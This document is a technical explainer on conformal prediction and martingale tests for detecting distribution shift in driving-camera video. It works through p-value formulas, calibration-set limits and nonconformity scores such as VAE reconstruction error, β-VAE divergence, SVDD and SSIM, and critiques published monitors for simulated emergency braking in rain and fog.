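# Inductive conformal prediction and martingale tests for detecting distribution shift over time in driving video

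## Distribution shift in driving video and what a detector is asked to do

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. In a car that steers or brakes by itself, a neural network converts each camera image into a steering angle or a distance to the vehicle ahead. The network was trained on recordings that cover a limited range of weather, light and traffic. Its errors should be about as large as they were in testing within that range, but they can be far larger outside it. The output is only a number of metres or degrees, so it doesn't indicate how large the error is.

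A runtime monitor is a second program that checks the images while the car is driving and raises an alarm when they no longer resemble the training data, so that a human or a different controller can take over. Some monitors use conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new observation among observations held back for comparison. This method bounds the rate of false alarms without a model of what road images look like. However, the bound depends on assumptions about how the images relate to one another, and consecutive video frames fit those assumptions poorly.

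### An emergency brake in the rain

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built an emergency-braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 m away. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the remaining distance 20 times a second, and a controller sets the brakes from that distance and the car's speed. The network's 8,160 training images all came from precipitation settings between 0 and 20 on CARLA's scale of 0 to 100, so they showed light rain at most. In testing under the same conditions, the network's estimates were off by 0.56 m on average. In one such run, the car started 97.56 m away at 96.84 km/h and came to rest seven seconds later, 1.98 m short of the stopped vehicle.

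In another run, the rain grew heavier during the approach, and its setting passed 20 after two seconds. The distance error climbed to almost 11 m, the controller did not stop the car, and the car hit the vehicle ahead. The simulated rain affects only the image, so slippery tyres did not contribute to the collision. At that starting speed, a car covers about 1.3 m between two frames and 27 m in a second, so even a short delay in an alarm matters.

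In the simulator, out-of-distribution (OOD) frames are easy to identify because their rain setting is above 20. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) defines OOD data more generally as data whose underlying recording conditions follow a different distribution from the conditions behind the training set. It acknowledges that some changes in the conditions barely alter the image, and a monitor that looks only at images cannot detect those. A frame at 20.5 looks much like a frame at 19.5, although only the first is labeled OOD. In the paper's test drives, rain increased by 0.1 to 0.5 units per frame, so an alarm 20 frames after the setting passes 20 would come at a setting between about 22 and 30 if the rain were still increasing.

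### Kinds of shift

Rain that builds up over several seconds is a gradual shift. Its first OOD frames are nearly normal, so some delay before the alarm is unavoidable. A sudden shift changes the images from one moment to the next, as when a car drives out of a tunnel into a downpour. In a second experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos, the sudden shift occurs when black lines come into view that an attacker has painted on the road to make a steering network take a different path.

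One or a few odd frames do not necessarily mean that the distribution has shifted. In one light-rain drive, the car passed a speed-limit sign that the monitor's image model could not reproduce accurately. The readings were briefly abnormal but returned to normal after the car passed the sign, and the distance network was unaffected. More training data would not remove the problem, since drives always include something new, so a usable monitor has to ignore such brief anomalies.

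Other anomalies are visible only in the order of the frames. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) give the examples of a camera that freezes and keeps sending the same image, and a car that skids. If the camera in the braking example froze at 60 m, the network would keep reporting about 60 m until the impact, from an image that looks ordinary. Kaur and colleagues call a clip a temporal anomaly if it would pass for in-distribution once the time order is ignored, for instance by shuffling its frames. The shuffling test suits the skid better than the frozen camera, because shuffling identical images changes nothing. The frozen clip fits the definition because each image is normal on its own. Rain, fog and snow are non-temporal anomalies, since one frame is enough to show them. Two earlier monitors that examine frames one at a time did poorly when Kaur and colleagues tried them on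 frozen-camera clips.

### The statistical vocabulary

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the data may contradict. For a driving monitor, the null hypothesis is that the new frame comes from the same distribution as the training images. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Conformal methods calculate it by giving every image a nonconformity score, which is higher for stranger images. The p-value is the share of images, among the held-out images and the new frame together, that score at least as high as the new frame. In the braking example, 2,040 held-out images formed this calibration set. If about 20 of them score at least as high as the new frame, its p-value is about 1%.

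The simplest alarm rule flags every frame whose p-value falls below a threshold such as 1%. A flag on an in-distribution frame is a false alarm, and under the null hypothesis its probability is at most the threshold. Laxhammar and Falkman, in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, describe the p-value itself as the probability of a false alarm, which is imprecise because the bound is the threshold, while the p-value varies from frame to frame. A small p-value does not prove a shift. Cai and Koutsoukos list three explanations for one: a rare image from the training distribution, an image from outside it, or training data that were not independent and identically distributed.

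A missed detection is a shift that passes without an alarm. Detection delay is the time from the start of the shift to the alarm. In the braking example, it is the number of frames from when the rain setting passes 20 until the alarm. A false alarm rate also needs a unit, because a rate of 1% per frame means far more false alarms than a rate of 1% per drive.

Papers also evaluate monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the alarm threshold varies, the curve plots the share of OOD clips that the monitor catches against the share of in-distribution clips that it wrongly flags. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD clip gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen in-distribution clip, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is not tied to a particular threshold and does not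 measure detection delay, so a high value does not show how often a monitor would raise false alarms on a normal drive or how long it would take to detect a shift.

Two observations are independent if knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. Exchangeability is a weaker property, which requires only that every reordering of the data be equally probable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the example of two binary digits that come out as 01 or 10 with probability 3/8 each and as 00 or 11 with probability 1/8 each. The digits are exchangeable because swapping them changes no probability, but they are not independent, because after a first 0 a 1 is three times as likely as another 0.

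A conformal p-value requires only that the new frame be exchangeable with the calibration images. Twenty frames of steady heavy rain could be exchangeable among themselves and still look nothing like the calibration set. A whole drive violates this requirement more plainly because the order of its frames matters. The obstacle grows from frame to frame, so a shuffled drive looks nothing like a real one. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge in their 2022 article that the inputs are correlated in time and not exchangeable. They shuffle the recorded images before splitting off the calibration set, but this does not make frames that arrive live and in order exchangeable.

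### From one frame to an alarm

Once the rain in the braking run has passed 20, the monitor feeds a frame to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. This autoencoder was trained on the same light-rain images as the distance network, and it rebuilds details such as rain on the ground badly. The squared difference between the frame and its reconstruction is the nonconformity score. The monitor ranks this score among the 2,040 calibration scores and gets a small p-value. It then combines the p-value with others into one running quantity. Cai and Koutsoukos compute this quantity with the formula of a martingale, a kind of betting account that grows when small p-values keep coming. The alarm sounds when the accumulated evidence crosses a preset level.

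The detector has to do all of this before the next frame arrives, 50 milliseconds later. Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder monitor took about 37 milliseconds per frame when it made ten reconstructions of each image, but about 75 when it made twenty. These timings only partly support their description of their monitors as comfortably fast enough.

Without the accumulation step, the monitor is close to useless because it raises too many false alarms. At 20 frames a second, an hour of driving contains 72,000 frames. If the monitor flags every frame with a p-value below 1%, and each frame taken alone satisfies the null hypothesis, the expected number of false alarms can reach 720 an hour, or one every five seconds, on a drive where nothing has changed. At that rate, the seven-second braking run alone would produce an average of 1.4 false alarms. Correlation between frames doesn't change these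 averages, but it makes the alarms cluster, as they might around a speed-limit sign.

Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms only to a point. One false alarm an hour would require a threshold of 1 in 72,000, but a p-value computed by ranking a frame among 2,040 calibration images cannot fall below 1 in 2,041. Even a detector that raised an alarm only for frames stranger than every calibration image would raise about 35 false alarms an hour. A lower threshold also misses more real shifts. Cai and Koutsoukos plotted the scores of in-distribution and OOD frames from their rain drives, and the two groups overlapped, which they attributed to the rain building up gradually. No threshold on a single frame's score separates the groups, but the overlap shrank when they combined several p-values.

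The same tension shows up in newer monitors that classify individual frames. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that labels CARLA frames as safe or unsafe, a somewhat different task from detecting shift. A stripped-down version flagged nearly all the unsafe frames, but it also raised false alarms on at least 95.6% of the safe ones.

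Pooling p-values over time helps distinguish a lasting shift from a single strange frame, because a shift produces a sustained run of small p-values and a strange frame produces only an isolated one. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends martingales for detecting lasting shifts, but not as a replacement for screening single outliers. Detection takes time because the evidence builds up over several frames. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) says a good monitor should detect a shift quickly whenever it happens. In driving video, that includes a shift that begins after an hour of uneventful driving.

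### A short history

Angelopoulos and colleagues trace conformal prediction with a separate calibration set to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues, and credit Vovk and colleagues with the first book on the subject, in 2005. In *Testing Exchangeability On-Line*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2003) turned conformal p-values into a running test. Their exchangeability martingale is the capital from a series of bets against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable, and growth in that capital is evidence that they are not.

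Laxhammar and Falkman used the p-values to detect anomalies in ship tracks for surveillance. Their conformal anomaly detector originally had to recompute the score of every old example whenever a new one arrived. Laxhammar and Falkman (2015), in *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories*, avoided this recomputation by using a fixed calibration set, and the alarm rate on real vessel tracks matched their chosen threshold.

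Camera images also required a new kind of score, because earlier ones, such as the distance to the nearest training examples, require the monitor to store the training set, which is impractical for video. The 2020 monitors of Cai and Koutsoukos instead used neural networks that learn the score in advance. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) kept the calibration set and the martingale but changed the network. Kaur and colleagues, comparing the driving monitors up to 2022, credit those of Cai and Koutsoukos and of Ramakrishna and colleagues with a guarantee on false detections but not with the ability to find temporal anomalies. A monitor by Feng and colleagues, which tracks motion between frames, can find such anomalies but lacks the guarantee. Kaur and colleagues claim both for CODiT. Their credit to Cai and Koutsoukos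 looks generous, because the two wrote in 2020 that the p-values from their autoencoder are independent and uniformly distributed, but stated in their 2022 article that they are not.

Meanwhile, statisticians proposed using the martingales to signal when a deployed prediction algorithm needs retraining (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, *Retrain or not retrain*, 2021). These martingales rank each new observation among all earlier ones, so after a shift the strange observations enter the comparison group and later ones begin to look normal. A fixed calibration set avoids this problem but breaks the classical argument for the martingale, which relies on independent p-values. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points this out and derives a replacement. The driving monitors of Cai and Koutsoukos have combined a fixed calibration set with the classical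 formula since 2020.

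## Turning one frame into a calibrated p-value

A raw nonconformity score has no natural scale. The autoencoder in the braking example might rebuild one frame with a squared error of 40 and the next with 55, and neither number shows whether the frame is unusual for light-rain driving. Conformal methods provide a scale by ranking the new score among the scores of normal images. The ranking is fair only if the network was trained on both the new frame and the normal images, or on neither.

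### Full conformal prediction

Training the autoencoder on every available image and then comparing a new frame's score with the training images' scores doesn't work, because a network usually fits its training images a little too closely. A normal new frame would tend to score higher than those images and wrongly appear unusual.

Full conformal prediction removes the imbalance by adding the new frame to the training set before training. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the method then treats the new frame exactly like the old ones. If it comes from the same distribution, its score is as likely as any other to be the highest. This requires a training method that does not favour particular positions in the data set. A network trained on frames in random order qualifies, because every frame has the same chance of coming first.

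The monitor has to train again for every frame, which takes too long. Cai and Koutsoukos trained their autoencoder with 350 passes through 8,160 images, about 2.9 million image presentations, and the braking system allows 50 milliseconds between frames. The version of full conformal prediction they describe as background is even slower because it scores each image against all the others. With 10,200 stored images and one new frame, it would require 10,201 separately trained autoencoders per frame. A score based on distances to the nearest stored images needs no training, but a new frame can still change the nearest neighbours of any stored image, so the monitor would have to recheck every old score.

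### The inductive version

Inductive conformal anomaly detection (ICAD) trains the network only once, before the car drives. The developer splits the normal images into a proper training set and a calibration set, trains the network on the proper training set, then uses it to score every calibration image and sorts the scores. On the road, the monitor scores the new frame with the same network and finds its place in the sorted list. With 2,040 calibration scores, a binary search takes at most 11 comparisons. The monitor stores only the network and the 2,040 scores, not the images.

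The ranking is fair because the network was trained on neither the calibration images nor the new frame. Holding out calibration images leaves fewer for training. In the braking experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos avoided this by generating 2,040 extra images with the same random simulator settings. In their experiment with painted road lines, they had only 633 images, which they split at random into 506 for training and 127 for calibration.

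The score function has to stay fixed once training ends. If a developer keeps adjusting the network until the calibration images score low, new normal frames will again seem more anomalous than they are. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* lists several off-the-shelf detectors, including COPOD and ECOD, whose scores don't come from a fixed function after training, and warns that p-values computed from them are not valid.

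### The formula and why it works

Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the calibration scores and $a_{\text{new}}$ the score of the new frame. The conformal p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i\le n:\ a_i\ge a_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1},$$

where # counts the calibration scores that meet the condition. The added ones in the numerator and the denominator both stand for the new frame, which always scores at least as high as itself.

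Suppose 2 of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new frame's score. Then p = (1 + 2)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. If all the scores differ, the new frame is the third strangest of 100, and a normal frame has a 3% chance of landing in the top three.

The guarantee is that if the new frame is exchangeable with the calibration images, the probability that p is at most ε is itself at most ε, for any threshold ε between 0 and 1. The proof needs only counting:

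1. Let k be ε(n + 1), rounded down. The p-value is at most ε exactly when no more than k of the n + 1 scores, counting the new one, are at least as large as the new one.
2. Call any of the n + 1 scores "extreme" if no more than k of them are at least as large as it is. There can't be more than k extreme scores. To see this, take the smallest extreme score. All the extreme scores are at least as large as it is, so they all belong to its count, and that count is at most k.
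3. Now mix up the n + 1 scores and forget which one belongs to the new frame. By exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new frame's. The chance that the new frame has an extreme score is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is at most ε.

The argument applies to any collection of n + 1 scores, so it also holds on average over all such collections. It does not depend on the content of the images or the quality of the network. Angelopoulos and colleagues reach the same result by treating the p-value as a permutation test, which compares the data with reshuffled copies.

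The probability is over both the draw of the calibration set and the draw of the new frame. It applies to a single frame, so it does not determine how often false alarms occur when thousands of frames share a calibration set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that sharing a calibration set makes the p-values of different inputs depend on one another.

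The driving monitor of Kaur and colleagues uses the formula with the added ones and flags a clip when p is strictly below the threshold. With 99 calibration scores, no ties and a threshold of 0.03, its false-alarm probability is 2%, because it doesn't flag a p-value of exactly 0.03. Their proof gives 3%, which is the probability for a rule that also flags p-values equal to the threshold. The 3% is still a valid upper bound for their rule.

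### Ties and randomised p-values

Even for a normal frame, this p-value isn't uniform between 0 and 1, because it can only take the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1, and ties push it upwards. If every image gets the same score, p is always 1. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the methods that accumulate p-values over time are easiest to analyse when the p-values are exactly uniform.

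A randomised version achieves this. The monitor draws a number ξ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$p_\xi=\frac{\#\{i\le n:\ a_i>a_{\text{new}}\}+\xi\,\bigl(1+\#\{i\le n:\ a_i=a_{\text{new}}\}\bigr)}{n+1}.$$

If one of the 99 calibration scores is larger than the new score and one equals it, the ordinary p-value is 0.03, while the randomised one falls anywhere between 0.01 and 0.03. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the probability of a randomised p-value at or below ε is exactly ε. The drawback is that the same frame can get a different p-value if it is tested again. With n calibration scores and no ties, the two p-values differ by at most 1/(n + 1), which is tiny for a large calibration set but can decide the outcome when the threshold is also tiny.

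### How calibration size limits the p-value

With n calibration images, the smallest possible ordinary p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is why the minimum in the braking example is 1 in 2,041. With 127 images, it is 1/128, or about 0.008. Every frame that scores higher than all the calibration images gets this value, no matter how much higher it scores, so moderately heavy rain and a completely blocked lens could produce the same p-value. Cai and Koutsoukos report p-values of almost 0 for the painted-line attack, but with 127 calibration images the corrected formula could not have given less than about 0.008.

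This matters most when a developer wants very few false alarms. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), a particle-physics paper, recommends choosing the size of the calibration set according to the smallest p-value the application has to resolve. The threshold of 1 in 72,000 for one false alarm an hour therefore needs at least 71,999 calibration images, which is almost exactly an hour of video. A single hour-long drive would not be enough, though, because its neighbouring frames are nearly copies of one another and the proof assumes that the new frame is interchangeable with the calibration frames.

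Randomisation doesn't usefully get around the limit. If a frame is stranger than all 2,040 calibration images, its randomised p-value is uniform between 0 and 1/2041, so it falls below 1 in 72,000 only about 2.8% of the time. Whether the monitor flags the frame depends entirely on the random draw, and an even stranger frame would have no better chance of being flagged.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* describes methods that make better use of a small data set. Cross-conformal methods split the data into several parts and, for each part, train a model on the others, so every image is used for both training and calibration. They produce a finer grid of p-values, but their guarantees differ from the exact one above. Another option fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and computes the p-value from the curve. This can give arbitrarily small p-values, but the smallest ones depend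 on the shape of the curve where there are no data, and there is no guarantee for a finite calibration set.

Changing the weights of the calibration images makes the p-value's resolution worse. A developer might give drizzle images more weight than dry ones because the car will drive mostly in drizzle. In the particle-physics application, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* found that weighting raised the smallest possible p-value by a factor of about 2.4. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) proves that this minimum equals the new observation's share of the total weight. If that share is above the alarm threshold, no score can trigger an alarm.

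### The p-value of zero

In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos left out the 1s added to the numerator and denominator. Their p-value is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score, divided by n. In the example with 99 scores, this gives 2/99, or about 0.02, instead of 0.03. A frame that scores higher than every calibration image gets a p-value of zero.

Their formula looks reasonable, and as an estimate it is. If the calibration images are independent draws, it is an unbiased estimate of the share of normal images that would score at least as high as the new frame. But an unbiased estimate of a p-value isn't a valid p-value, as Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed for a closely related test in genetics. In their setting, a researcher compares an observed result with m simulated ones and divides the number of simulated results at least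 as large by m. If there is no real effect and there are no ties, this fraction is equally likely to be 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. There are m + 1 such values, so it is zero with probability 1/(m + 1). The probability that it is at or below a threshold ε is

$$\frac{\lfloor m\varepsilon\rfloor+1}{m+1},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. However strict the threshold, this can't be lower than 1/(m + 1). Adding one to the numerator and the denominator biases the estimate upwards by just enough to restore the guarantee.

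The same calculation works for a frame ranked among n calibration images. Assuming exchangeability and no ties, the two calibration sets from the 2020 experiments would give the following probabilities of flagging a normal frame.

| Calibration images | Threshold | With the added ones | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 1% | 0.78% | 1.56% |
| 127 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.78% |
| 2,040 | 1% | 0.98% | 1.03% |
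| 2,040 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.15% |

The error hardly matters for a single frame tested at a 1% threshold with 2,040 images, but it becomes serious when a method multiplies many p-values together. Phipson and Smyth make a similar point about testing thousands of genes at once, where the relative error in the smallest p-values matters most. With 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them.

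The martingale formula of Cai and Koutsoukos multiplies terms of the form $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, with κ between 0 and 1. The exponent is negative, so a term becomes infinite when p is zero. One zero makes the whole product infinite, even if the other nine p-values in a ten-frame window are ordinary. Averaging over different values of κ, as Cai and Koutsoukos did, doesn't help, because the product is infinite for every κ below 1. On a normal drive at 20 frames a second, with 2,040 calibration images, a zero would occur about once every 100 seconds on average. Adding one to the numerator and denominator of each p-value prevents zeros, so a single frame can multiply the product by at most about 22.6 when κ is 0.5.

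It isn't clear how much this affected the published results. One normal braking run took 140 frames. If the 108 in-distribution test runs were about that long, they contained roughly 15,000 frames, and the formula should have produced about seven zeros. Yet several detector settings gave no false alarms in any of the 108 runs. The code may have kept p-values above zero, although the printed algorithms include no such step. Or these runs may have contained no frame stranger than all the calibration images. Strange frames tend to come in clusters, which makes this more likely.

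### What a small p-value can mean

Even a correctly computed p-value is not the probability that the frame is normal. A single frame also isn't enough to tell whether a small p-value comes from a rare normal image, a real shift or a violated assumption, which can happen if the developer also used the calibration set to tune the network.

The share of flags that mark a real shift depends on how common shifts are. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 frames are OOD and that a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90 of them. It will also flag about 999 of the 99,900 normal frames, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct. The conformal guarantee still holds, because it limits the share of normal frames that the monitor flags rather than the share of flags that are wrong.

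The guarantee also doesn't limit how many shifts a monitor misses. A monitor that gave every frame a random score would flag about 1% of normal frames, as guaranteed, but also only about 1% of frames in torrential rain. A real score can do even worse on a particular kind of shift. Thick fog hides detail, so an autoencoder might reconstruct a foggy road with less error than a clear one, and the foggy frames would then get large p-values.

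A cleverer way of ranking the scores is unlikely to fix this. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a related result for prediction sets. Any method that gives the conformal guarantee for all exchangeable data and ignores the order of its reference data is equivalent to full conformal prediction with some choice of score. They advise anyone disappointed by the results to look for a better score.

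## Scores for how unusual a frame or clip is

Any score that the developer fixes before calibration keeps the false-alarm guarantee, but the score determines which shifts produce small p-values. If the score were the average darkness of an image, the p-values would drop at nightfall, but not in a rainstorm that left the average unchanged.

### Reconstruction error

The autoencoder in the braking example is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder summarises an image x with a set of numbers called latent variables. For each of them it produces a normal distribution instead of a single value, and the decoder rebuilds the image from values drawn at random from these distributions. Training maximises

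$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr),$$

where z stands for the latent variables, q(z | x) for the encoder's distributions and p(z) for the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term rewards accurate reconstructions. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

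If x̂ is the reconstruction, the squared-error score is

$$a(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 .$$

Cai and Koutsoukos draw several reconstructions of each frame, which averages out the randomness in sampling. The extra reconstructions add little information about the frame itself, because a road sign that the decoder can't rebuild raises the score in every one.

Reconstruction error can miss unusual images because the network never sees any in training, so nothing forces it to reconstruct them badly. In *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) added artificial rain to dry drives from Synthia, a simulated data set. The AUROC of reconstruction error was below 0.5, meaning that rainy frames tended to have lower error than dry ones. With the same kind of rain on nuScenes, a set of real city drives, the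 AUROC was 0.871. Feng and colleagues suspect that white rain stands out better against the darker nuScenes images.

Fog can lower the error by hiding detail. Feng and colleagues measured this loss of detail with image entropy, which is high when the pixels in small neighbourhoods vary a lot. Fog lowered the entropy considerably, while rain hardly changed it. Their correction increases the reconstruction error of images whose entropy H(x) is below the training average:

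$$a(x)=\max\!\left(1,\frac{H_{\text{train}}}{H(x)}\right)\cdot \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x),$$

where MSE is the mean squared pixel error. If the training average were 6 and a foggy image had an entropy of 4, its error would go up by half. The formula printed in the paper has a minimum where this one has a maximum. That looks like a slip, because the minimum would leave foggy images uncorrected, contrary to the paper's own description. The correction can't do much for rain, since rain barely affects the entropy.

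### Divergence in the latent space

A monitor can also use the latent variables directly instead of the reconstruction. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) uses a β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term in the training objective by a number β. A β above 1 is meant to encourage "disentangled" latent variables, each of which responds to one feature of the scene, such as rain or brightness. The paper's network has 30 latent variables and a β of 1.4.

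The score is the average KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for each of L selected variables and the standard normal distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it works out as

$$a(x)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\tfrac12\bigl(\mu_l^2+\sigma_l^2-1-\ln\sigma_l^2\bigr).$$

A variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 contributes 0 to the sum, while one with μ = 2 and σ = 1 contributes 2. The algorithm printed in the paper adds the divergences instead of averaging them, but this doesn't change the p-values as long as the calibration scores are also sums.

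Ramakrishna and colleagues selected five of the 30 variables using three simulated scenes with different amounts of rain and three with different brightness. In each scene, they measured the average change in each variable's KL divergence from one image to the next, and they kept the variables for which this average differed most between scenes. This rule would discard a variable that stayed at one value throughout the light-rain scene and at another throughout the heavy-rain scene. Such a variable would track the rain perfectly, but it would show no change between consecutive images in either scene.

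The advantage of this approach is that it can suggest a cause. Ramakrishna and colleagues assigned one variable to rain and another to brightness. When they increased only the rain in a test scene, the evidence from the rain variable crossed its alarm threshold, but the evidence from the brightness variable didn't. However, the variables were weakly separated by the measure they used, the mutual information gap, on which the best network they found scored 0.0018. The gap compares how much information the two most informative variables carry about a feature, and it would be 1 if one variable carried all the information and the next carried none.

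According to the published procedure, the search for a good β trained each candidate network on all 6,000 training images, and 2,000 of those later served as the calibration set. If the final monitor used a network from that search, its calibration scores were probably too low, and the false-alarm guarantee doesn't apply. The five variables were also selected using scenes that supplied calibration images.

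A shift that affects only the 25 discarded variables can't change the score. Feng and colleagues also found that a variable among the most informative on one data set could drop out of that group when they trained the same kind of network on another, so the selection has to be repeated for every new data set.

Even the selected variables can respond in the wrong direction. A variable that carries information about normal images has a positive KL divergence on those images. If a shift removes the feature it encodes, the encoder's distribution may move closer to the standard normal one, which lowers the score. This may have happened in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), which tested a closely related β-VAE score on 27 drives with thickening fog. The score missed all 27, with an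 AUROC of 0.29, so the foggy images tended to score lower than the normal ones. It also missed all 27 snowy drives, but its AUROC of 0.99 shows that it separated those images well and that the alarm threshold was at fault. The problem with fog was the score itself, and no alarm threshold for high scores would have worked well.

### Scores linked to the network's task

Reconstruction error weights every pixel equally, although a network that estimates distance may hardly use the sky. In *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021) tried two ways of linking the score to the network's task.

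Their VAE for regression estimates the distance c to the vehicle ahead and rebuilds the image within a single network. The latent variables no longer have one fixed reference distribution. It now depends on the estimated distance, so the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(c\mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\bigr)-\mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid c)\bigr)\bigr].$$

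The nonconformity score is still the reconstruction error.

The score was meant to detect changes in the output as well as in the image. However, the network computes its distance estimate from the image, so the score depends only on the image. It can't detect a change in the relation between the images and the true distance if the images stay the same. Cai and colleagues tested a change in this relation by doubling the size of the vehicle ahead, but that also changes the image. They acknowledge that using the output brought no significant improvement over methods that use only the input.

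Their other idea, saliency weighting, made more of a difference. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network from the distance estimate and assigns each pixel a relevance r according to how much it contributed. For an image of height H and width W with C colour channels, the score becomes

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{HWC}\sum_{h,w,c} r_{h,w}\,\bigl(x_{h,w,c}-\hat x_{h,w,c}\bigr)^2,$$

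where c now numbers the colour channels. A badly rebuilt cloud adds almost nothing if the distance estimate didn't depend on it.

To test the weighting, Cai and colleagues left all distances between 15 and 45 m out of the training data and then ran 50 drives that covered them. The monitor missed 11 to 14 of these drives without the weighting, depending on its settings, and two or three with it. However, the weighted score caused three or four false alarms in 50 normal drives, while the unweighted score caused none.

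Such false alarms could come from ordinary braking, because the weighted score rises towards the end of the manoeuvre. In one of their normal drives, the vehicle ahead filled more of the image as the car closed in on it, so more pixels became relevant and the p-values fell. The score also relies on the monitored network to identify the relevant pixels. If a strange image causes that network to miss an obstacle, the weighting suppresses the reconstruction error where the obstacle is.

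### Distance from a learned centre

A VAE learns to rebuild images, and its usefulness for spotting strange ones is a by-product. Deep support vector data description (SVDD) trains a network φ for anomaly detection itself. The network maps each image to a point, and training pulls the points for normal images towards a fixed centre c by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert_F^2 .$$

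W stands for the network's weights, and the last term, whose strength λ sets, keeps them small. The score of a new frame is its squared distance from the centre:

$$a(x)=\lVert\phi(x;W)-c\rVert^2 .$$

This objective has a useless solution. A network that mapped every image to c would have no error on the training images, but all scores would be zero and every p-value would be 1. Cai and Koutsoukos guard against this by leaving out the network's bias terms, the constants that layers normally add to their outputs, because with them training could set the weights to zero and the network could still output c for every image. They also start from a network already trained as an autoencoder and place the centre at the average of its outputs on the training images.

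A milder form of the same problem remains. Training rewards the network for ignoring whatever varies among normal images, because that variation pushes points away from the centre. A network that learns to ignore light rain might therefore ignore some heavier rain too. In the braking experiment, the SVDD monitor still raised an alarm in every heavy-rain drive, but nothing in the training objective prevents the network from ignoring heavier rain. The score also does not identify the cause of a shift, since a dark image and a rainy one can lie equally far from the centre.

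### Distance to a stored image

Yang and colleagues avoid storing the whole training set, as nearest-neighbour scores normally require, by keeping a small set of representative images, which they call memories. The score of a new frame is its distance to the closest memory:

$$a(x)=\min_{m\in M} D(x,m).$$

The distance comes from the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images in small windows at matching positions. For windows with mean brightness μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and covariance σ₁₂,

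$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_1\mu_2+c_1}{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{12}+c_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+c_2},$$

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical windows give 1.

This formula responds directly to fog. If fog cuts the contrast in a window to a quarter but leaves the pattern intact, the second factor falls from 1 to about 0.47, ignoring the small constants. Reconstruction error has no such built-in response, and its results on fog vary. Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.96 for it in fog, while Kaur and colleagues measured 0.52, barely better than chance. One group used light rain as the normal condition and the other used clear weather, so the shifts that a learned score misses depend on its training data as well as its formula.

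To choose the memories, the algorithm picks a training image at random, sets aside all images within a distance d of it, and repeats this with the remaining images until none are left. Then it tries replacing individual memories with other images and keeps a replacement if it reduces the total distance from the training images to their nearest memories. With d = 0.2, the algorithm chose 141 memories from about 2,000 training images. A replacement can reduce the total distance but leave an unusual training image more than d away from every memory.

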